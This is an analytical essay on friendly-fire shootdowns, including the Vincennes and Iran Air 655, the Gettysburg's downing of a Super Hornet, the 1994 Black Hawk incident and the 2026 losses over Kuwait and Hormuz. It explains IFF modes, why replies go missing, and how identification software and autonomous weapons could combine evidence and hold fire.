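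The crew had reason to expect an air attack that weekend. Iran had recently moved at least one F-14 fighter to Bandar Abbas, an airport that military and civilian aircraft shared. Commanders had also warned of increased hostile activity around the Fourth of July.

On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired on the ship's helicopter. Captain William Rogers went after them, entered Iranian waters during the fight and opened fire at 06:43 UTC. Four minutes later, Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late and heading almost straight towards the ship.

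The table compares the Aegis record of the airliner with what the crew did and reported. Distances are in nautical miles from the *Vincennes*.

| Time (UTC) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did and reported |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles, 900 feet, civilian IFF code | Labelled the track "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 06:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet, 232 knots | Checked the airline timetable |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, 334 knots, civilian code only | Reported a military code and a possible F-14; the forward gun jammed |
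| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet, 353 knots | Rogers reported that he intended to fire at 20 miles; one officer suggested a commercial aircraft |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet, 360 knots | Rogers held fire; warnings continued |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, 371 knots | Reported falling altitude from about 06:53:45 |
| 06:54:05 | Just under 12 miles, over 12,300 feet, about 380 knots | Rogers turned the firing key |
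| 06:54:22 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet, 385 knots | Launched the first of two missiles |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet, 383 knots | The first missile hit |

Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. When the forward gun jammed, the crew swung the ship round at 30 knots to aim the other gun, and the turn threw books and loose equipment off the desks in the combat information centre. Rogers kept his own display on the boats and relied on spoken reports about the aircraft.

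He had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited, because nobody had detected the radar emissions that would have helped confirm a fighter. By 10 miles he thought he could wait no longer, since his missile defences became less effective inside that range.

### A military code from the airport

The F-14 label came from a signal that the airliner never sent. An IFF transponder can reply in several modes. Military aircraft use Mode II, while military and civilian aircraft both use Mode III. Flight 655 replied in Mode III, with the code 6760, from take-off until the missiles hit. But about three minutes into the flight, the crew member supervising identification reported a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s, and announced a possible F-14 to the whole team.

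The supervisor had seen the code on a separate IFF readout. When he selected an aircraft, this readout received replies from that aircraft's distance, but the window it covered did not move with the aircraft. According to Fogarty, he selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds without moving the window. The airliner flew on towards the ship while the window stayed set to the airport, where any of several parked military aircraft could have replied. Atmospheric conditions that morning carried radio signals unusually far over the sea, so the ship could plausibly have picked up a transponder on the ground.

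Aegis's main computers automatically matched IFF replies to tracks and never recorded a Mode II reply from Flight 655. But an operator tagged the track as an F-14 on the large shared screen, so anyone who looked at it saw the mistaken identity next to accurate radar data.

The crew had several chances to correct the F-14 label. They checked the timetable but did not find the flight. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a Navy historian's account, attributes this partly to the dark room, a difference in time zones and the flight's late departure. At 06:51 an officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard, but nobody else questioned the label.

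Rogers also asked his admiral, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, for agreement to fire. Less agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first. Less had no usable live data from the ship, so he could not check the identification, and his approval was based on the same mistaken report as Rogers's decision.

The warnings did not help either. Some went out on a military distress frequency, although arriving ships had been briefed that commercial aircraft would not answer it. The warnings on the civilian distress frequency described the aircraft by course and speed or position, and Fogarty thought a pilot might not realise they were meant for him. He also thought the pilot, busy climbing and talking to air traffic controllers, was probably not listening to that frequency.

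### The climb that the crew reported as a descent

The altitudes that reached Rogers were correct until the airliner was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, who relayed track information to the captain's team, began to report that it was descending. He spoke whenever the circuit was free because he feared that the gunboats were distracting everyone, and towards the end he was reportedly yelling. Three others came to believe that the aircraft was descending, though not necessarily independently. Within 20 to 30 seconds of the first report of a descent, Rogers decided to fire.

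The display made this error harder to catch. Aegis's large screens could not show altitude, so an operator had to read it from a small text panel and compare it with an earlier reading. Rogers's senior air defence adviser had one of these panels in front of him, but he passed on the reports of a descent without checking the panel. He later explained, "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He had worked with those people before and found them reliable.

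Rogers had seated this adviser next to him and left a less experienced officer at the console that normally coordinated air defence. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, concluded that this removed a second check on the operators' reports. The tapes suggest the less experienced officer was struggling. In the last minute or so he repeatedly pressed the button to engage, although the system was prompting him to select a weapon first.

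Fogarty could not establish why the operators thought the airliner was descending. He suggested that the coordinator might have read out only the range, which was falling as the airliner approached, and that his listeners took it for altitude. The coordinator might also have confused the two numbers himself. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which the coordinator, once sure that he was watching an F-14 attack, unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. This could explain why he did not notice the contradiction, but it could explain almost any other misperception equally well.

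Cox blames a reused track number. The *Vincennes* first tracked the airliner as 4474, while the nearby frigate USS *Sides* tracked it as 4131. Aegis correctly matched the two tracks to the same aircraft, kept 4131 and dropped 4474. The number 4474 was then reassigned to a US Navy jet over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away. According to Cox, Rogers asked about 4474 and was told that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the Navy jet.

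The speeds fit this explanation. After the battle, the *Vincennes* reported that its target had been flying at 445 knots. Aegis had recorded 448 knots for the Navy jet but no more than 385 for the airliner. Fogarty's only reason for ruling out a mix-up between tracks was that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. He did not address what would happen if someone asked about the airliner by its old number.

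The timing fits less well. Aegis had dropped the reused 4474 track no later than about 06:53:45, roughly when reports of falling altitude began to reach Rogers. One operator remembered a descent starting earlier, between 25 and 20 miles. The reused number might therefore explain why people first thought the aircraft was descending, but it does not explain why they kept reporting a descent until the missiles launched.

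Some of the crew seem to have misremembered events from after the shootdown as happening before it. Several people recalled that the target was at about 7,800 feet when the ship fired, but the airliner passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell towards the sea. The crew's version also shaped the first public account. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe initially announced that the plane had been diving, at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, and was outside its normal air corridor. It had stayed inside the corridor, though between three and four miles from the centre line.

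Senior officers disagreed about how much these errors mattered. Crist thought the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that it was decisive, and did not consider the false military code critical either. He argued that without the F-14 label, Rogers would still have faced an unidentified aircraft that had taken off from a military airfield, was flying straight at him during a battle and was not answering warnings. Crowe has a point about the code, because an attacker could have sent a civilian code or none. His argument about the descent is weaker because, although a climbing aircraft could still have attacked, Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent.

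### What the crew of the *Sides* concluded

Commander David Carlson, captain of the *Sides*, judged the same aircraft harmless. His ship was about 18 miles from the *Vincennes*, and his crew had heard the *Vincennes* report an F-14. They pointed a missile-control radar at the aircraft, which would probably have made a military pilot react, but the aircraft did not respond. They also detected no fighter radar. Carlson saw that the aircraft was at about 11,000 feet and would not come close to his ship, and he did not regard the F-14 as much of a threat to ships. He therefore turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane.

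Some of Carlson's crew had gone further and identified the aircraft. One operator read its civilian IFF code and its altitude of 7,000 feet and concluded that it was the regular Iran Air flight, which ships' crews called a "HAJ" flight. A crewmate recalled that they had told the officer directing the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it. Another witness described growing excitement and yelling about a commercial aircraft in the last minute. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Carlson did not learn until minutes after the shootdown that his specialists had recognised the commercial transponder.

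Carlson did not send his assessment to the *Vincennes*. Cox writes that Carlson assumed the Aegis radar gave Rogers a better picture than his own. This was a reasonable assumption about the radar, but the *Vincennes* crew were not using its data properly, and Carlson did not know how they were interpreting it.

The crew of the *Sides* reached the right answer from information available at the time, but they might not have done so in Rogers's position. They were not fighting gunboats, and the aircraft was not flying towards them, which was one of Carlson's reasons for dismissing it.

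Carlson later argued that the captain's temperament also mattered. The Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes* quotes him as saying that restraint "was not her long suit" and that the ship had earned the nickname "Robo Cruiser". Carlson was defending his own judgement as well as criticising another captain's, but Cox's account partly supports him. Cox describes the Iranian shots at the helicopter as a short burst, probably a warning, and notes that Rogers's pursuit broke standing orders to stay out of Iranian waters. If Rogers had stayed out, he might have had more attention to spare for the aircraft.

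### The *Gettysburg* fires on its own carrier's jets

In December 2024 the *Gettysburg* was directing air defence for the carrier *Harry S. Truman*'s strike group in the Red Sea. The group was fighting the Houthis, a Yemeni rebel movement that had been firing drones and missiles at ships. On 21 December the carrier launched its first strikes of the deployment on Houthi targets, and the Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the crew had expected.

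Early on 22 December local time, shortly before midnight UTC, two F/A-18 Super Hornets were coming in to land on the carrier. The crew of the *Gettysburg* mistook the first for an anti-ship cruise missile and fired at it. Its two airmen watched the missile rise, assumed it was meant for a drone and then saw it turn towards them. They ejected just before it hit, and rescuers recovered both. About a minute later, the cruiser's crew fired at the second jet. Its pilot lit the afterburners and waited one more second to eject, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Air Force Times, citing the Navy's investigation, reports that the crew also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire.

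The *Gettysburg*'s crew had much worse data than the crew of the *Vincennes*. The *Gettysburg*'s IFF equipment had been failing intermittently during the deployment. Watchstanders told investigators that at times it showed old replies, failed to show replies in the military's Mode 5, or failed to match replies with tracks from the network through which ships share radar data. Link 16, which ships and aircraft use to exchange positions and tracks, had also been degraded for weeks. That evening it was down from about six until just after nine. It was working again by the time the ship fired, but investigators still listed a problem with its position reports from friendly aircraft among the ship's deficiencies.

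The *Gettysburg*'s crew also had to reduce the SPY-1 radar's coverage while recovering a helicopter, and it stayed reduced until shortly before they fired. This probably gave them less time to watch how the returning jets were flying. The E-2D, an early-warning aircraft overhead that could have filled the gap, was having trouble with its radar.

The evening's plan did little to help identify the jets. Not every unit had received the air wing's air defence brief, and the strike group's air and missile defence commander had not fully approved it. As the Houthi attack developed, commanders reassigned some strike jets to defend the ships. Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded the *Gettysburg*, was surprised by the change and called his superiors to object. Some radio messages went unacknowledged as the aircraft returned. Observers on the cruiser came to believe that every friendly aircraft had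 already landed, and the system had tagged the two Super Hornets as "unknown".

The watchstanders did not know the IFF was not working, because nobody had properly reported the faults up the chain of command. Investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. When IFF works, a contact's failure to reply is useful evidence. Suppose 98 of every 100 friendly aircraft reply and no hostile missile does. Silence is then 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. If the ship's equipment is broken and shows no replies, silence is equally likely from both and does not help the crew tell them apart. A crew unaware of the fault will still treat the silence as strong evidence of a threat.

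### Calls to stop firing

The strike group staff soon had evidence that the target was friendly. At 11:25 p.m. the group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the display had earlier shown a hostile missile. Then someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the staff's battle watch captain did not cancel the engagement or order anyone to hold fire. The War Zone reports that people on the cruiser ignored or did not hear the calls to cease fire.

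The cruiser fired at both jets between 11:25 and 11:26, so even a competent supervisor would have had only about a minute to understand the first mistake and order a cease-fire to prevent the second. Such an order would still have been useful during the next four minutes, because the crew had targeted a third aircraft and the staff could not be sure the crew would not fire again.

The ships' limited practice together made such an order less likely. The cruiser had operated with its strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident. It rejoined the group in the Red Sea three days before the shootdown and took no part in planning the strikes, although it was responsible for the group's air defence. One strike group official told investigators that the ships had never had a chance to find out what did not work and try something else.

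### How the Navy divided the blame

Investigators put most of the blame on the commanding officer, finding that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" (Breaking Defense, *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*). They also faulted people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. They believed the commanding officer could have understood and reduced both the equipment problems and the crew's lack of proficiency.

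The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), gives the equipment faults less prominence. It lists three contributing causes: too little training with the strike group, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion. It does not mention IFF or Link 16, so a reader of the summary alone might think that a better crew would have prevented the shootdown.

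Officials who briefed reporters were more open about the software. One said the problem with how IFF worked alongside other systems was "not just a cruiser issue" and that the Navy had found it "across the board". Another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident to correct deficiencies in Aegis. That sum covers more than the IFF fault, and the corrections were still under way when the officials spoke in December 2025. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives.

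A software fault shared across the fleet makes past success less reassuring to commanders. More than 30 American warships had taken part in these operations, but each ship that avoided friendly fire was only limited evidence that Aegis and its IFF worked, because ships with the same fault can all be vulnerable until the conditions that expose it occur. CNAS's worry that identical autonomous weapons could all make the same mistake applies here too, even though people were making the decisions.

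### What a machine would have done

The 1988 case supports automation more strongly than the 2024 case. Fogarty wrote that if Rogers had relied only on the information from his ship's computers, he "might not have engaged". The computers had the right altitude, speed and IFF code, and a gun battle could not affect them. One of the ship's automatic identification rules labelled a track "assumed enemy" only if it flew at 1,150 knots or more, about three times the airliner's speed. A program that required either a military code or a descent before firing would not have fired on Flight 655.

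Someone writing such a program in 1988 might not have included that requirement. The standing orders were to label every aircraft from Iran an assumed enemy, and they included a warning that a suicide attacker might behave normally. Software that followed those orders would have given the airliner the same label that the crew gave it at 06:47. Whether it then fired would have depended on the rule its programmers had chosen for an unidentified aircraft that kept approaching and did not answer. Crowe's argument that Rogers had enough reason to fire without the F-14 report applies equally to a machine with the same instructions.

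A rule that protected anything resembling an airliner would also have given attackers a way to approach the ship, because Iranian military aircraft sometimes used civilian codes and flew along commercial routes. Even with accurate data, someone would still have had to decide how much risk to accept to the ship and how much to airliners.

The Navy could have gained much of the benefit while leaving the decision to fire with Rogers rather than a computer. Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the IFF readout follow the selected aircraft, and Crowe suggested a label showing whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. Software could also have alerted Rogers that his crew had tagged a track as an F-14 when the computers had recorded only a civilian code and a steady climb. These changes would have addressed the two clearest mistakes.

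Automated identification would have been harder in 2024. A computer working from the *Gettysburg*'s tracks would have had the same unreliable IFF, data-link problems and "unknown" labels. If its rules treated an unknown object approaching the carrier during a missile attack as hostile, it would probably have fired too. Patriot's software had treated the Tornado's lack of an IFF response in much the same way in 2003.

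The people in the strike group had some information that the tracking system lacked. They could hear a pilot on the radio and could have asked the carrier which aircraft were still due to land. The investigators judged the captain's decision wrong based on "the totality of information available" to him, which included more than the tracks on his screen. An automatic system could use such information only if its designers connected it to the carrier's landing list and gave it a reliable way to receive a cease-fire call. The crew had those channels but did not use them in time, so having people in charge did not by itself prevent the shootdown.

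An automatic system could have helped the *Gettysburg*'s crew if it had monitored its own inputs. For example, it could have queried aircraft the crew knew were friendly, such as the helicopter landing on their deck. If a friendly aircraft with a working transponder did not appear on the display, the software could warn the crew and stop treating a missing reply as evidence of a threat. It would have to repeat the check throughout a battle, because a system with an intermittent fault can pass a test and fail minutes later.

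## Telling friend from foe by transponder, procedure and eyesight

The crew of the *Gettysburg* took a missing IFF reply as a sign of danger, but their own equipment was at fault. How strongly a missing reply indicates a threat depends on how the exchange works and how many things can interrupt it.

### How IFF works

An IFF interrogator, usually mounted on or beside a radar antenna, sends a short group of pulses at 1,030 megahertz. A transponder that recognises the group replies at 1,090 megahertz. The delay gives the transponder's distance, the antenna's direction gives its bearing, and software attaches the reply to the nearest radar track. The reply therefore indicates a transponder's position, and an operator or software must still link it to the right aircraft. The *Vincennes* crew linked an airliner to a reply that probably came from a parked aircraft.

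In the older modes, the interrogator sends two pulses, and the gap between them determines which type of reply it requests. The gap is three microseconds for Mode 1, five for Mode 2 and eight for Mode 3. The reply has 12 positions that may or may not hold a pulse, which allows 2¹², or 4,096, codes. An enemy with a receiver can record a code and copy it.

| Mode | Users | What the reply gives | Encrypted |
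|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Military | A short code for the mission or role | No |
| 2 | Military | A code for the unit or individual aircraft | No |
| 3 (civil name: A) | Military and civil | A code that air traffic control assigns | No |
| C | Military and civil | Altitude | No |
| S | Military and civil | A permanent aircraft address and other data | No |
| 4 | Military, now retired in NATO | Proof that the aircraft holds the current key | Yes |
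| 5 | Military | The same proof, an aircraft number and, at a second level, position | Yes |

Mode 4 added cryptography. The interrogator and transponder hold the same secret key, which crews load before the flight and replace on a fixed schedule. The interrogator sends an enciphered challenge, and the transponder uses the key to determine which of 16 possible delays to use before replying. An enemy without the key has a one-in-16 chance of guessing the correct delay, but the interrogator sends many challenges. The chance of guessing correctly five times in a row is about one in a million (16⁵ = 1,048,576).

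Before Mode 5, an enemy could record a genuine challenge, retransmit it and see who answered, which gave away the positions of friendly aircraft. Mode 5 ties each exchange to the time of day, so a recorded challenge soon stops working. It also uses a newer cipher, spreads the signal over a wider band to make jamming harder, and varies the timing of replies so that those from aircraft flying close together are less likely to interfere with each other. Just before firing, a shooter can send a last query, called a "lethal interrogation", that even a transponder on standby will answer. However, an exchange can now fail if the two clocks disagree.

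NATO members set mid-2020 as the date for replacing Mode 4 with Mode 5, after the American services had tested the new mode jointly. Mode 5's best-documented performance in combat, aboard the *Gettysburg*, is discouraging. A better cipher does not help if the equipment fails to show replies or match them to tracks.

In a coalition, some friendly aircraft may be unable to answer an identification query because they lack compatible equipment or the right keys. The Office of Technology Assessment warned in 1993 that identification technology too sensitive to share with allies would be of limited use, above all in alliances that form at short notice.

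### Why a friendly aircraft may not answer

Silence has many innocent causes:

- The transponder has lost power or broken, as the Tornado's probably had in 2003.
- The crew has switched it off. Crews often do this on purpose near enemy territory, because a reply also reveals the aircraft to anyone listening, and they may forget to switch it on again.
- The crew loaded an old key or the wrong code, or the aircraft's clock has drifted.
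- A wing or the fuselage blocks the antenna during a turn, or a hill is in the way.
- Replies from two aircraft overlap, or so many interrogators are asking at once that the transponder cannot answer them all.
- The aircraft is civilian, or belongs to an ally without the right equipment.
- The reply arrives, but the receiving equipment loses it or attaches it to another track.

Repeating an unanswered query takes little effort and is worth doing, but it helps with only some causes of a missing reply. An antenna blocked by a wing will usually come clear within seconds, while a dead transponder won't reply however often it is queried. Ten unanswered queries are therefore not ten independent pieces of evidence that an aircraft is hostile, since a single fault can cause all of them.

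The other problem is that friendly aircraft usually far outnumber hostile ones. Suppose 1,000 aircraft cross a defended area, ten of them hostile. The hostile ones never reply, and 98 percent of the friendly ones do. That leaves about 20 silent friendly aircraft, so a crew that fired at every silent aircraft would shoot at ten enemies and 20 friends. Silence raises the probability that an aircraft is hostile from 1 percent to about 34 percent, but the aircraft is still more likely to be friendly.

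The Office of Technology Assessment expected most shooters to hesitate to fire on a contact only because it had not answered an identification query. It suggested looking for enemies among these contacts with techniques that need no cooperation from the target, such as recognising the type of aircraft.

### Routes, altitudes and shared tracks

A friendly aircraft with a dead transponder can still signal that it is friendly by how it flies. Planners give returning aircraft a safe corridor, a band of heights and a range of speeds, and sometimes a turn to make at an agreed point. They often also set a coordinating altitude, with helicopters below it and jets above, which keeps aircraft apart and gives crews on the ground some idea of what to expect at each height.

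All this works without a radio, but commanders change plans faster than staffs can distribute them. A damaged jet short of fuel will take the direct way home. A jet diverted to chase drones, as some of the *Truman*'s were, may come back by an unpublished route. Planners can widen the corridor to allow for this, but that also gives more room to an enemy who has worked out where it is.

On Link 16, a data link for sharing tracks, a friendly aircraft reports its own identity and position, which should reduce guesswork. The receiving computer matches that report to its own radar tracks largely by comparing positions, so a position error can become an identity error. A radar misaligned by one degree places an aircraft 60 kilometres away about one kilometre to the side of its true position (60 × π/180 ≈ 1.05). If two jets are a kilometre apart, the friendly label can end up on the wrong one. Labels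 can also swap when two aircraft cross. If the link drops, the last report may stay on the screen and go out of date.

A far larger alignment error may explain the loss of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, which an Iranian air defence crew shot down minutes after it left Tehran on 8 January 2020, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had fired missiles at bases housing American troops in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. According to Iran's investigation, the crew had moved their launcher without realigning its radar to north, so its bearings were wrong by more than 100 degrees, and an airliner climbing away on a normal route looked like a target approaching from elsewhere. The operator tried to report the target, failed to get through, and fired without the approval he needed. This account comes from the state whose forces fired, and Canada and Ukraine rejected the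 report as inadequate. If its explanation is correct, routinely comparing the radar's readings with the known positions of airliners would have exposed the fault, because every airliner would have appeared out of place by the same angle.

### The Black Hawks over northern Iraq, 1994

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters in clear weather over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The United States and its allies were enforcing a no-fly zone there to protect the Kurds. Air controllers aboard an AWACS radar aircraft were supervising the airspace. About eight minutes passed between the fighters' first radar contact and the missile launches, and nobody was threatening the fighters.

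Aircraft had orders to use one Mode 1 code inside the zone and another outside it. The helicopter crews kept using the outside code after entering, apparently unaware that they should change it, so the F-15s' Mode 1 query found no match. The lead pilot then tried Mode 4 and got a friendly reply for about a second, then nothing. A later attempt also failed. Investigators could not establish why, but they suggested mistakes in operating the interrogator, faulty transponders, overlapping replies from the two helicopters, and hills that blocked the signal.

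The written plan required fighters to sweep the zone before anyone else went in, which should have kept the two flights apart. But the helicopters routinely went in earlier, and the fighter pilots' schedule did not show them. Scott Snook, an Army officer wounded by friendly fire in Grenada, calls this "practical drift" in *Friendly Fire* (2000). Each group had slipped into habits that suited its own work, and these did no visible harm until the day the groups depended on one another to follow the plan.

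The controllers had information the pilots lacked. One controller had spoken to the helicopter crews and knew they had entered the zone, but another was handling the fighters. The helicopter crews had stayed on the frequency for aircraft in transit, so they could not hear the F-15 pilots reporting them. Hills had also hidden the helicopters from the AWACS radar, and their symbols had dropped off the controllers' screens. When the lead F-15 pilot reported a contact, the controller answered that he saw nothing there. Three minutes later the pilot reported it again, and the controller confirmed a radar return but did not say whose it was. By the time the fighters closed in, the AWACS screens were showing the helicopters' IFF replies.

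The pilots then had to rely on eyesight. The lead pilot flew past at about 450 knots, roughly 1,000 feet to one side, and called the helicopters "Hinds", the NATO name for a Soviet-built attack helicopter that Iraq flew. The Black Hawks had fuel tanks on stub wings, which made their outline somewhat like a Hind's, and the pilots had little training in recognising helicopters. The wingman made his own pass and said "tally two", which means only that a pilot can see two aircraft. The leader took this as agreement, and each pilot fired one missile. The Air Force court-martialled only one person, an AWACS officer, and the court acquitted him.

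Most of the five checks (two IFF modes, the flight schedule, the controllers and the visual pass) produced no evidence of identity. The pilots had no matching code, no helicopters on their schedule and no warning from the AWACS, and these gaps made them expect an enemy before they looked. The only positive sign of identity before the visual pass was the one-second Mode 4 reply, which was correct.

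### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz, 2026

Officials have confirmed little about the three F-15Es lost over Kuwait. CENTCOM put the time at 11:03 p.m. on 1 March in Washington, just after seven the next morning in Kuwait. Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones were attacking at the time. All six crew members ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the mistake. CENTCOM's phrase "Kuwaiti air defenses" could mean a fighter or a missile battery on the ground.

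*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (The Aviationist, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report in which an unnamed US official said that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot launched three missiles at the American jets. A second official, also unnamed, said this happened soon after several Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace. Central Command declined to comment because the investigation was still open.

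Video gives that version some indirect support. It shows one F-15E flying straight and level until a fairly small explosion. The F-15E can warn its crew of radar-guided missiles but not heat-seeking ones, so The Aviationist suspects a Sidewinder, a heat-seeking missile that the F/A-18 can carry. Its warhead weighs 9.4 kilograms, while those of the radar-guided alternatives weigh 20 kilograms or more. The War Zone thought three shootdowns with no deaths suggested small missiles fired from behind, though it did not rule out a ground-based launcher.

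Later articles have repeated this account as fact. Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) states without qualification that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot down all three jets. The article describes a report from the Congressional Research Service, which works from open sources and has no access to classified damage assessments. An updated edition of that report, *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), cites Central Command for the loss of three F-15Es to friendly fire and does not name a shooter in that entry. Air Data News' *F-15 fighter jet crashed over Kuwait under unclear circumstances* notes that neither Central Command nor Kuwait's defence ministry has publicly confirmed the weapon. In late September Valduga wrote that public information still did not fully explain the misidentification. The fighter account is probably right,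 but it is no better supported than it was in March.

If this account is right, a pilot fired on three friendly aircraft in daylight. A wrong code or a broken transponder could explain a missing reply, but The Aviationist points out that Western air forces normally require visual identification when other means fail, and that the pilot presumably knew allied aircraft were nearby. The pilot may have looked and still misidentified the jets, because the F-15E has two engines and two tails, like the F-14s and MiG-29s that Iran has flown. The pilot may also have fired all three missiles because of a single mistake, since someone who has decided that one jet is hostile will probably think the same of the jets flying with it.

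The F-16 incident of 4 December is even less clear. *US Says F-16 Fighter Downed Near Strait of Hormuz* (Lee, 2026) reports that American officials at first treated it as a likely hit by an Iranian surface-to-air missile, and the headline of i24NEWS's *US F-16 likely shot down by Iranian missile near Hormuz* (2026) gave the same explanation. Iran's armed forces said that another American F-16 had shot the jet down by mistake, but a semi-official Iranian news agency credited Iran's air defences.

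On 6 December Central Command gave its first public explanation for the loss of the F-16, blaming another American aircraft but calling the assessment preliminary, according to Pitas and Lang (2026) in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*. *Pentagon Drops Term ‘Friendly Fire’ After US Fighter Jet Goes Down* (Frank, 2026) reports that officials have not named the other aircraft, explained the mistake or disclosed whether anyone fired a weapon. It is also unclear whether anything hit the F-16 directly, according to Slayton (2026) in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*. Iran's military was apparently right that the cause was American, but its claim about a second F-16 remains unconfirmed.

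The two days of uncertainty were dangerous because, as Lee observes, the belief that an Iranian missile was responsible may have increased the pressure on President Trump to respond with force. A mistake about who fired can lead to an exchange of fire that the original mistake alone would not have caused.

On the same day, the Pentagon retired the phrase "friendly fire". Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that "incorrect targeting" would now describe "the engagement of U.S. or allied forces by friendly units". He argued, reasonably, that there is nothing friendly about it. But in ordinary English the new phrase would also cover a missile aimed at the wrong house. It also draws attention to the final step, although the Office of Technology Assessment found that fratricide was usually "the last link in a chain of mistakes". Discomfort with the old category dates back to at least 1991,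 when a Marine Corps spokesman said the service was reluctant to say which deaths were friendly fire because it did not want to "start painting guys with a different brush". Researchers who count incidents from before and after the change will have to search for both terms.

### Drones that carry no transponder

Iranian drones were in the air before both of these incidents, and drones make nearly every method of identification harder. A small quadcopter has no military transponder. Some Mode 5 transponders are light enough for medium-sized drones, but one costs far more than a cheap attack drone, and troops lose drones so often that an enemy would have many chances to recover the equipment. If hardly any friendly drones can reply, a missing reply gives almost no information about whether a drone is hostile.

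Air defence crews may not be able to tell whose drone it is from its type, since opposing armies buy the same commercial models and parts. Small units launch drones at short notice, often without telling the crews around them. In Ukraine, troops on both sides have jammed and shot at their own drones.

Larger drones can carry a transponder, but the operator has to switch it on. In February 2024 the German frigate *Hessen* fired two missiles at a drone over the Red Sea that was not identifying itself, after asking allies in the area whether it was theirs. Both missiles failed. The German defence ministry later confirmed that the drone was not hostile, and German press reports identified it as an American Reaper. The crew had taken proper care, but asking allies works only if the question reaches the one that owns the aircraft.

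When friendly drones are flying, defenders can also mistake a hostile one for one of their own. After a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan, in January 2024, officials first told reporters that the defenders might have confused it with an American drone returning at about the same time. That mistake would have been a false negative, and a force that loosens its rules to protect its own drones should expect more false negatives.

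The cheapest remedy is probably to use a drone's existing link to its operator. Many drones send their position over this link, and the operator's equipment could pass it on to air defence crews without new hardware on the aircraft. Jamming would cut the link when crews need it most, so commanders would still need to reserve blocks of airspace and time for friendly drones, and those reservations can go out of date.

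### Rules for combining the evidence

Software that combines several sources of identity usually starts with the odds that a contact is hostile and updates them with each piece of evidence:

odds after = odds before × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × *L*₃ …

Each *L* is the probability of seeing that evidence from a hostile contact divided by the probability of seeing it from a friendly one. An *L* above 1 raises the odds that the contact is hostile, and an *L* of 1 leaves them unchanged.

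The multiplication is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent given the contact's true identity. Suppose one contact in 100 is hostile, and three signs each have an *L* of 10. If the signs are independent, the probability that the contact is hostile rises to 91 percent. If all three come from the same mistake, they count as no more than one sign, and the probability is only 9 percent. A system that counts an operator's label, a copy of that label on the data link and a colleague's agreement as three signs could therefore fire at something that is probably friendly. To prevent this, the software has to store where and when each identification originated, and count reports with a common origin only once.

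A valid encrypted reply should count for far more than silence, so a contact that replies briefly and then goes quiet should stay marked on the display as probably friendly. The reply could have come from another aircraft nearby, so it doesn't prove the contact is friendly, but it is a reason to hold fire and look again.

Identification software must be able to leave a contact classified as "unknown". If it has to label everything friend or enemy, it will force a decision on every silent airliner and every aircraft with a broken transponder. Air defence forces already have orders for handling unidentified contacts. Under "weapons free", a crew may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at what it has identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a direct order. An autonomous weapon should start from weapons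 tight, so that failing to identify a contact as friendly is not enough to make it a target. Switching the weapon to weapons free should require a deliberate order from a named commander.

Holding fire on unknown contacts is risky because an enemy who gives no positive sign of hostility can come closer. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that very strict rules could add more deaths from enemy fire than they prevent from friendly fire. But it also found that in many of the 1991 incidents the shooter was in no imminent danger and could have been more deliberate, as was also true of the F-15 pilots in 1994. Software could calculate how long the crew can safely wait before a contact is able to do harm, and use that time to repeat queries, call other units or send an aircraft to look. An incoming missile leaves almost no time for these checks, so designers should require especially good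 evidence that an object is a missile before the self-defence rules apply.

A self-check like the one that could have warned the *Gettysburg*'s crew needs a threshold for sounding the alarm. If aircraft already known to be friendly normally answer 98 percent of queries, a batch of 50 queries to different aircraft should produce about one silence. Five or more silences would occur by chance in about one batch in 300. An alarm set at five would catch a serious IFF fault quickly, but a ship that completed 300 batches a day would get about one false alarm a day. The same approach works for radar alignment and data links, whose reports can be checked against the known positions of aircraft or landmarks.

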